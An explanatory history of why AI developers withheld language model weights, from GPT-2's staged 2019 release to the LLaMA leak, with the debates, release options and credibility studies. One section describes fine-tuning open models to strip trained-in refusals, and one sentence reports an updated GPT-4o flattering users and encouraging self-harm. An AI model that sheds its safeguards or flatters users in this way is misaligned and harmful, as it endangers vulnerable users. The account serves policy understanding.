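# Why developers withheld language model weights, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the LLaMA leak in 2023

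## What it means to withhold a model's weights

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Between 2019 and 2023, several organisations that built such models withheld the weights, which other people would have needed to run them. The best-known early case is GPT-2, which the research company OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to publish in full. Developers in those years cited the risks of disinformation, spam, fraud, harassment and abusive content. Biological weapons later became the main argument for keeping weights private.

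### Weights and what a holder can do with them

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to predict what text comes next. The model converts the text it receives into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each fragment that might follow. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly over a very large body of text so that the predictions improve. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists four versions of GPT-2, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. At four bytes each, 1.5 billion weights take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

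Making that file is expensive, but copying it is cheap and takes only as long as a download. Kapoor and colleagues put the training of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta published in 2023, at 3.3 million hours on specialised chips, or around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. The code around the weights is usually short and often public, so whoever has the weights has nearly everything the developer paid for.

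Someone who holds a model's weights can run the model on a private or rented computer, and by default the developer sees none of that use. This lets a hospital use the model without sending patient records outside the building, and it lets a fraudster use the model without the developer seeing. A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. Researchers have adapted open models to Thai in this way, and anyone with a collection of propaganda can use the same method to make a model produce more of it.

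Fine-tuning also undoes safeguards. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs, and anyone who has the weights can switch them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable such safeguards. They add that even when a model's safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove them. Closed models are also partly vulnerable, because customers who fine-tune them on the developer's servers can weaken their refusals. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed and had no refusals to remove, so the worry in 2019 was that someone would fine-tune it to do something worse.

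### From no access to open weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access that developers can give to a system, from no access for anyone outside the developer to public release of the weights, code and training data. Five options matter most for the events of 2019 to 2023.

| Option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do | Example |
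|---|---|---|---|
| No access | A description at most | Everything | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| API access | Answers to requests they send over the internet | Watch use, limit it, change the model, close accounts | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| Weights for approved researchers | A download, after an application | Turn applicants away; object if someone breaks the licence | LLaMA (Meta, 2023) |
| Staged release | Smaller models first, larger ones later | Stop before the next stage | GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) |
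| Open-weight release | A download for anyone | Publish corrections, which users may ignore | GPT-J (EleutherAI, 2021) |

Through an application programming interface (API), a customer's program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those servers. A chat website such as ChatGPT works the same way but gives the user fewer controls. Outsiders can still learn about a model through an API. EleutherAI, a decentralised group of researchers who favour open models, worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by testing them through OpenAI's API.

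Approving researchers individually is the least stable of the five options. Solaiman called the gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this, though she still thought it a useful barrier. Her example of a leak was Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked in 2022, twelve days after its makers began offering it on their own servers. Her paper appeared in February 2023, shortly before LLaMA leaked.

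In a staged release, a developer makes its work available in steps over time. In OpenAI's version, the developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and assesses the effects between steps. Other writers use the term for releasing a single model to increasingly large groups of people. Solaiman places staged release near the closed end of her scale, which fits the first months, but by the last stage the public has everything. The developer gains time to look for misuse and change its plans, but it cannot take back what it has already published.

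An open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the programmer's sense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. A licence can forbid spam but is hard to enforce against an anonymous spammer, so the deciding factor for misuse is whether people can download the weights. Not everyone who downloads them can run the model, since the largest models need more computing power than an ordinary household owns.

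### Why publication is final

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The developer can take down its own copy, and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove theirs, which hinders casual misuse. But people who have already saved the weights can keep them and share them through peer-to-peer networks, in which computers exchange files directly, with no central site to shut down.

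Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same year that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

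Control over access also lets a developer act against particular users. In a comment to a US government agency studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) described how it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. OpenAI sells API access, so it has an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is clear. However, a developer can close only the accounts it recognises as abusive, and abuse can be hard to recognise because a charity and a fraudster may ask for much the same persuasive letter.

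A developer can have reason to withhold a model's weights even without proof that publishing them would cause harm. Publishing can't be undone, so if better evidence is on its way, waiting keeps both choices open. OpenAI reasoned along these lines when it put GPT-3 behind an API.

Delaying the release of a model's weights has two drawbacks. During the delay, outside researchers cannot examine the model closely, and a few rich companies continue to decide how it behaves. The delay also does very little to protect people once another group has trained a similar model and put its weights online. Much of the dispute between 2019 and 2023 depended on the empirical question of how long that takes.

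### Marginal risk

A model's ability to write spam does not settle whether releasing it would do harm. Suppose a spammer wants to send one advertisement for fake pills to a million people. He needs a single paragraph, which he can write in ten minutes or copy from last year's campaign. A model could save him those ten minutes, but his harder tasks are finding addresses and machines to send from, and getting past filters that delete most of his messages unread.

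Now suppose he wants a different message for each recipient, with the name of an employer and a plausible reason for writing. At ten minutes a message, one person would need more than eighty working years to write a million of them. The model removes this main obstacle, so the added harm could be large. But it could be small if the filters mostly check who is sending and where the links lead, and pay little attention to the prose.

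The relevant measure in both cases is marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools, including closed models. Kapoor and colleagues assess it in six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. On phishing, they observe that the filters in email services and operating systems catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

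Marginal risk can also be a reason to withhold weights. Kapoor and colleagues found that it was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because a fine-tuned open image model lets people with no skill produce pictures of a specific person far more easily than Photoshop does.

How much risk an open release adds depends on the baseline. It may add a good deal compared with a world without language models. But if spammers can already buy the same text through an API, the release adds only the misuse that the API's owner would have noticed and stopped, which may not be much. The baseline also changes, because each release becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one. Kapoor and colleagues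 concede that their framework also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

They published it in 2024, so developers in 2019 did not have it, though they could have asked the same question. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available.

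### Where matters stood in 2018

In 2018, machine-learning researchers normally published what they built. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the field's norms "strongly point towards openness" and that other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property. The report had 26 authors, from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere.

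*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed several dangers involving text, including spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to the victim. Tailoring takes skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between sending a few good messages and many poor ones. The report expected AI to ease this trade-off. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets, and a high proportion of recipients clicked on the links. In politics, the report predicted personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts and floods of machine-generated noise that would bury real information. It offered little evidence of actual harm and identified no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI. It also described spam filters as an example of good defence, since a large email provider can learn from all its users' mail at once.

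Brundage and colleagues then asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or not publish at all. They offered several ideas, more as possibilities for study than as recommendations. Researchers might assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or share it only with organisations that met certain conditions. Under what they called "central access", customers would use a system through a provider without seeing its technical details. The API that OpenAI launched two years later largely fits this description.

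They did not expect restriction to stop well-funded attackers, who could steal what they wanted, but they thought a combination of measures could reduce the danger from less capable ones. They also warned against using misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy. The warning applies to much of what followed, because a company with a product to sell has a commercial reason to keep its weights private and can cite the risk of misuse without mentioning it.

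Later in 2018, before GPT-2 existed, OpenAI included a similar expectation in its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The clause specifies no threshold or particular harm and does not mention weights.

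Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, gave 80,000 Hours an interview the day the company announced GPT-2 (*whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*). He said that others had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI was openly giving misuse as its reason, in the hope of starting a debate.

### Main events, 2019 to 2023

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, publishes a small version and withholds the largest.
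- **May to November 2019:** OpenAI publishes the larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5 billion weights. Other groups build equivalent models in the same year.
- **2020:** OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API only.
- **2021:** EleutherAI publishes the weights of GPT-J.
- **2022:** Meta makes its OPT models downloadable, and BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, publishes BLOOM. In August, Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion.
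- **February to March 2023:** Meta offers LLaMA's weights to researchers under a non-commercial licence, and the weights leak.
- **June 2023:** US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley write to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak.

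## February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds it

OpenAI, then a non-profit, first made the public case for withholding GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). It used the post to announce the model, show samples of its writing and explain why outsiders would get only a small version.

### The model and its writing

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The researchers found the pages by following links that had earned at least three points from other users on the discussion site Reddit. GPT-2 used an existing method and was a larger version of GPT, which OpenAI had released in 2018, with more than ten times the weights and training text.

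GPT-2's writing surprised people. For the best-known sample, OpenAI's researchers typed two sentences about scientists who had discovered a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them as a news story that included a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that in late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for one sentence that sounded plausible in context. He thought that if he had shown a colleague the unicorn story the day before the announcement and said that a machine wrote it, the colleague would not have believed him.

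OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. The researchers chose the published samples by hand and usually needed a few tries to get a good one. They estimated that about half of the attempts came out reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. A fraudster who sent the output unread would therefore send a lot of nonsense, though a propagandist who read each piece before posting it could discard half and still save most of the labour of writing.

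OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon customer reviews, which let them specify the star rating and product category of the reviews it generated. This was the closest the post came to demonstrating misuse, though OpenAI presented it as an example of controlling the output.

GPT-2 could answer questions about a passage as well as write. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper that accompanied the post, reported that it scored 55 on a test of this ability. It equalled or beat three of four comparison systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. But the misuse argument was almost entirely about writing. Toby Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, observes that language models could also help with the automated surveillance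 of text. He thinks withholding GPT-2 for that reason would have achieved little, because Google's BERT was already public and did such work about as well.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model. It published the technical paper, some code for generating text, and the smallest of the four versions of GPT-2 it had trained. This small model was about a thirteenth the size of the full model. OpenAI first said it had 117 million weights and later gave the figure as 124 million.

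OpenAI released the small model under a standard permissive software licence, with an added line asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to say clearly when they had used it to create something. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this line and doubted that it created a legal obligation.

The paper described how OpenAI had built GPT-2 and gathered its training text, so a competent group with enough money and patience could try to build its own version.

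### Four kinds of misuse

OpenAI wrote that it could imagine people using models like GPT-2 to:

- write misleading news articles;
- impersonate other people online;
- mass-produce abusive or faked posts for social media;
- mass-produce spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI did not rank these, estimate their likelihood or describe how any of them would work. Just above them, it listed four benefits, including writing assistants and better translation, with as little detail.

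OpenAI's post mentioned biotechnology once, alongside cybersecurity, as a field with long experience of debating what to publish when a result has clear potential for misuse. The post did not suggest that GPT-2 could help anyone make a biological weapon, and the model's poor performance on technical subjects gave little reason to think it could.

OpenAI's staff made the same points to reporters. David Luan, the vice president of engineering, told *Wired* that someone with malicious intent could use GPT-2 to generate high-quality fake news. Jack Clark, the policy director, said the team had quickly found it easy to produce malicious content, according to BetaNews' *Fake news*. Yet Clark also said that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though it might after two or three more years of progress. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* reported both this remark and Luan's.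 Clark's remark was much milder than the phrase "too dangerous to release", which soon became attached to the model.

### The argument as a set of premises

OpenAI did not lay out its reasoning formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Language models are making it cheap to produce coherent text, tailored to a purpose, in large quantities.
2. People who already deceive and harass others online will use cheaper text to do more of it.
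3. Some other researchers can build an equivalent model and publish it, but at first only a few will be in a position to do so.
4. Withholding the full model therefore buys time, which researchers, governments and the public can use to discuss the problem and prepare.

OpenAI decided to withhold the full model for the time being and promised to publicly discuss the strategy again in six months.

The samples supported the first premise fairly well. Miles Brundage stressed quantity as much as quality in his release-day interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a machine that writes coherently can also do so at a superhuman rate and scale.

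The second premise had much less evidence behind it. OpenAI pointed to earlier work on fake images, audio and video, and to political groups that already used bots, fake accounts and paid teams to intimidate people online. Those groups showed a demand for deception, but not that a shortage of text was limiting it. Lowe partly filled this gap. He noted that governments already recruited thousands of people to write slanted comments, so a machine would let poorer groups do the same and let governments do far more. He expected this to work because people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view, even a senseless one. This is plausible, but Lowe had no measurements of it either.

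As for the last two premises, OpenAI did not estimate how long the delay would last before somebody published a copy. A delay also helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. OpenAI suggested developing better countermeasures, having governments monitor the spread and effects of AI and, in a footnote, penalising misuse, but it could not make any of these happen within a few months.

OpenAI also had a reason to withhold GPT-2 that applied even if the model was not dangerous. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and said AI researchers would eventually have to work out norms for publishing risky research. If so, it made some sense to practise on a model whose release would not be a catastrophe.

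### How the decision took shape inside OpenAI

This second reason mattered inside OpenAI. Shevlane interviewed a senior member there, whom he calls Cameron, about the months before the announcement. During 2018 staff experimented with early versions of GPT-2, and Cameron began asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Some told him not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year he sat in an airport generating false news stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they grew more alarmed.

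Cameron said withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". He thought that unless laboratories started changing their publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it became important, perhaps five years later.

In January 2019, researchers at Google, a rival of OpenAI, published a blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues took this to mean that others would soon be discussing machine-written text, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

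Cameron was speaking in 2020 and had an interest in defending the decision, but his account isn't especially flattering to OpenAI. He describes colleagues' reactions to samples, which are decent evidence that the writing was good but weak evidence about what strangers would do with GPT-2 or whether its text would fool readers.

### Complaints about the announcement

Much of the anger that followed was about how OpenAI had presented its decision. It had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, while researchers elsewhere got only the small one. "No researchers that I know of got to see the large model", wrote the researcher Matt Gardner in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, complained of headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who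 created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair fear-mongering and a publicity stunt.

Lowe pointed out that publicity probably brings a non-profit like OpenAI more donations, and he conceded that nobody outside could know its main motive. He believed it was acting in good faith because he knew many of the people there, but he argued that the question of what to publish was worth answering even if OpenAI had raised it out of greed.

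Shevlane explains another reason suspicion came easily. A laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous also claims it is new, and researchers are protective of credit for new results. One of them joked on Twitter that GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 0.8 below the previous record on a set of Wikipedia articles, "So it's dangerous now." The joke relied on a test that suited it. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, pointed to another test, in which the model has to follow a long passage to guess a word. The previous record perplexity on that test was 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6, against 1 or 2 for people. He granted that most of the gain came from more data and computing power.

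Clark did not deny that OpenAI had courted the press. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass, and said most manufacturers would not open their publicity with the leak. He said OpenAI had opened with the model's risks because it knew that journalists thought the harms of AI got too little coverage, and it hoped for a better discussion. His colleague Amanda Askell added that OpenAI was at least being honest by telling people that it didn't feel comfortable releasing the model, and why, so that they could disagree.

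The result was mixed. The Next Web judged that the story immediately became about the withheld model and that few outlets reported the research straight. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, had helped develop some of the techniques behind models like GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he said that he had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, and that the wider community had woken up only when OpenAI showed what they could do.

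OpenAI caused a further dispute by calling the limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, waits for a repair and then publishes the details. EFF objected that no company could repair society's weakness for fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest. Howard found the comparison more useful. He likened a sudden release, which would have left nobody prepared, to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. He was reluctant to make such releases normal in AI. EFF was right about the missing date, but a warning can still be useful when no repair is coming.

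### Danger without experiments

EFF's more serious charge was that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. This is partly another complaint about presentation, since OpenAI could have published a thorough assessment and still withheld the weights. But it also concerns the decision to withhold them, because EFF argued that doing so stopped independent researchers from studying the risks OpenAI had listed.

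Clark agreed that the experiments were still to come. "We need to perform experimentation to find out what they can and can't do", he said in a *Guardian* report that Delano republished. On Twitter the next day he asked who should assess the risk of a system whose abilities only testing can reveal, and how. Askell and Brundage debated critics in *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, a live stream organised by the podcast TWIML. According to VentureBeat, they said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad.

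OpenAI wanted some confidence that release was safe before it published, whereas EFF thought that anyone who broke with the field's habit of openness should first show that release was dangerous. One doctoral student whom Shevlane interviewed saw a problem with relying on open study. He said with a laugh that "it's too late" by the time researchers who examine a public model find out whether people can misuse it.

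That is a fair argument for a pause, as long as someone does the work during it. OpenAI had not done much of it by February. Cameron recalled that in April 2019 a colleague on the policy team "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI and its partners ran their tests later that year.

### How long would secrecy last?

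Howard estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. The original GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each would cost about $5,300 per server, or around $50,000 in all, which he doubled to allow for mistakes. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

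According to Shevlane, an assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Zelikman, though he supported OpenAI, expected a copy to appear online within a few months. Outside groups built equivalent models before the end of 2019. By 2024, training one cost about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

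Howard thought a couple of months of breathing room was a good thing, but he most feared misuse by a foreign government trying to swing an election, which could easily find $100,000. He thought the delay would instead stop small organisations, including those that might have used the model to detect and answer propaganda. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar point in the live debate. She said that withholding GPT-2 would do little against malicious copying and would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources.

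This is a strong objection to any claim that withholding the model would stop state propaganda. It is a weaker objection to the claim that withholding would reduce spam, harassment and petty fraud, which are often committed by people who would never spend $100,000 on a language model but might well download a free one. OpenAI had named both kinds of misuse but had not said which the delay was meant to hinder.

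Howard did not choose between release and secrecy. He thought release would bring malicious use sooner and secrecy would leave fewer defences and less understanding, and he wrote that both sounded like bad outcomes.

### The cost to research

Researchers had built quickly on earlier language models because they could download them. EFF gave the example of BERT, which had already led to much further work less than six months after Google published it. EFF feared that large companies, which already have commercial reasons for secrecy, would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, added in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that open code and models let others check extraordinary claims. He did not doubt OpenAI's results, but its reputation rested on earlier work it had published in full.

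OpenAI's staff acknowledged that withholding GPT-2 had a downside. Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built things with the model, though he still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly. Askell and Brundage said that OpenAI had considered a partnership that would let vetted researchers use the model.

EFF and Zelikman disagreed less about researcher access than their titles suggest. EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model from the public, but asked it to give academics full access. Zelikman opposed public release but was willing to let non-profit institutions have the model under contract, for defined research. Such an arrangement carries some risk of a leak, but it would have answered much of the complaint that the dangers were untested. OpenAI had no programme of this kind ready in February.

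### Would people learn to distrust text?

The two essays in The Gradient differ most sharply over whether society could adapt to easily made fakes. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as atom bombs and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies removed from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same and, in Zhang's telling, society came through relatively unscathed. He expected society to adapt to text generators in the same way, and concluded that OpenAI should release GPT-2 to spread knowledge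 of it.

He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to worry about. In the unicorn story, the animals have one distinctive horn in the first sentence and four in the next, and he thought none of the samples OpenAI had shown were ready for malicious use. He later corrected part of his argument because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The samples on the correct page were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

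Zelikman replied that text is different from photographs because people online mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they can doubt a picture and keep talking. If they have to doubt that a person wrote the words, it is less clear what they should do. Websites could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymity, or users could listen only to people they already trusted, which would make forums useless.

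His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to end net neutrality, it received large numbers of fake ones in support, which were recognizable because they followed nearly identical templates. Paying people to write varied comments would have been very expensive. GPT-2 could write endless short, varied comments on any subject, and its trouble with long passages would hardly show in a two-sentence comment.

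Zelikman had the stronger argument about short comments. Zhang's remedy works when a reader is judging whether a particular claim is true. It is much less useful to a reader or government agency trying to judge how many people hold an opinion, because general suspicion would discredit real comments along with fake ones. Zhang's argument was stronger on fake news. Zelikman himself conceded that false stories already spread without being convincing or even consistent, which suggests that better prose would not help them much.

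Zhang limited his argument to technologies that do harm through what people believe. He agreed that the public should never have easy access to sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, but in 2019 he had no reason to count a language model among them.

Even Zhang would have accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, to give the public time to take in the news, and he asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was that dangerous. Zelikman said he would probably favour a delay of a fixed number of months if he believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time, but he didn't believe they would. In early March, staff from OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit forum, brought researchers and managers together over dinner to discuss whether company laboratories should check their work for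 malicious uses before publishing it. Shevlane reports that they did not agree, although one senior manager left keen to look into adding such a check to their own laboratory's review. OpenAI still had no release date for the full model, and in May it began to release the larger versions in stages.

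## May to November 2019: the staged release and what it found

In early May 2019, OpenAI, which had refused to publish the full GPT-2, said it would release the model in stages and give outside researchers access to the versions it was still withholding. Over the next six months, those researchers and OpenAI's own staff did much of the testing that critics had said was missing in February.

### Four versions in nine months

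| Date in 2019 | Weights | Earlier figure for the same version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, some code for generating text |
| Early May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training text, a first detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on the release, a model agreement for sharing with partners |
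| 5 November | 1.5 billion | None in common use | A better detector, an updated report |

The two columns of figures describe the same models. OpenAI wrote on GPT-2's GitHub page that its "original parameter counts were wrong due to an error" (a parameter is another name for a weight). The note mentions only the two smaller versions, but OpenAI also changed its figure for the third, from 762 million in May, before releasing that model, to 774 million in August. Both sets of figures stayed in use.

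OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of GPT-2 version and text-generation setting, including the versions it was withholding. Anyone could study how the full model wrote or train a detector on its output, but could not use the model to generate new text.

### What OpenAI weighed at each stage

OpenAI listed some of the factors behind its decision to release the 355-million version in May:

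- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model;
- how large a part people played in producing the text;
- how likely other groups were to build and publish an equivalent, and how soon;
- evidence of actual use, and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe;
- demonstrations of what was possible, such as the generator of product reviews from February;
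- how much demand there was for beneficial uses;
- the views of experts and other interested parties.

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted, and admitted it was still uncertain about some of them. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full model. It also believed that many others could already train something similar. If that was right, withholding this version longer would have achieved little.

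OpenAI had mixed evidence about the risks when it released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August. It reported that readers found GPT-2's news stories almost as credible as real ones and that software could not detect them reliably enough. It said the evidence on readers made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. But MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and several good uses, including tools that completed programmers' code, helped with grammar and answered medical questions.

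In August, OpenAI also said it planned to release the full model within a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change this. In May, it had still hoped research would give it the confidence to publish larger models, but now it planned to publish unless it found a reason not to. It did not say how serious a finding would have to be to stop the release.

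### The partners and their terms

Four institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 for OpenAI. Cornell University looked at whether people believed the text the models generated, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning made the generated text harder to detect.

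*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report by OpenAI staff and several of the partners, lists the terms. Partners could use the model only for approved research, could not share it, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Partners had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was very limited.

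These terms were meant to prevent leaks, but they also gave OpenAI a say over research into its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly because outside testers might otherwise fear losing access if they shared unflattering results. At least one of OpenAI's partners was willing to criticize such models. Middlebury's researchers called them "a significant and novel threat to civil society".

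The arrangement was also slow. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that each agreement needed detailed negotiation and that no standard form would suit everyone. Every extra partner made a leak or hack more likely, but a short list could leave out researchers with little computing power of their own. They suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models on the same terms.

### How believable readers found the stories

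Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, the founder of the group Politiwatch, ran three experiments between July and October 2019. OpenAI had given them early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The full account is *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), whose third author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI.

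In the first survey, Kreps and McCain imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a false story and has the model write the rest. They gave the 355-million-parameter version the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. About 500 people then read either one of these or the real article. Kreps and McCain published the results in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article that also ran in Al Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible synthetic text and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible text was statistically indistinguishable.

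OpenAI quoted only the 72% in its August post, and even the full range needs careful interpretation, because every respondent first read two genuine paragraphs from the *Times* and a person had discarded 17 of the 20 continuations. The survey therefore tested what a person and GPT-2 could produce together. That is a realistic way to run a propaganda campaign, but the survey provides little evidence about mass production without human involvement.

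The three chosen texts weren't very good, either. One made Ted Lieu, a real congressman, chairman of a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee". Another claimed that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stood for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives both as examples of errors the researchers meant to screen out, yet both are in the texts respondents read. Most respondents still called those stories credible, so either they read quickly or such mistakes did not bother them.

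For the October survey, people no longer selected the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of the same article. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per version each read a different story and rated it from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

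| Version | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | Increase over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | Not applicable |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

A score of 6.91 equals an average rating of 2.97 out of 4 on each question, just short of "somewhat" believable. It does not mean that the model fooled 69% of readers. Many respondents said they could not follow the story's logic. One complained that a story from the 355-million-parameter version had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars.

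OpenAI cared most about the last column. Each version had about twice as many weights as the one before, but the second doubling raised credibility much less than the first, and the difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant. Anyone could already download the 774-million version, so releasing the full model in November would add very little on this measure. OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it more inclined to release. Cornell's first survey, in August, had made it less inclined to, because the generated text came uncomfortably close to the *New York Times* in credibility.

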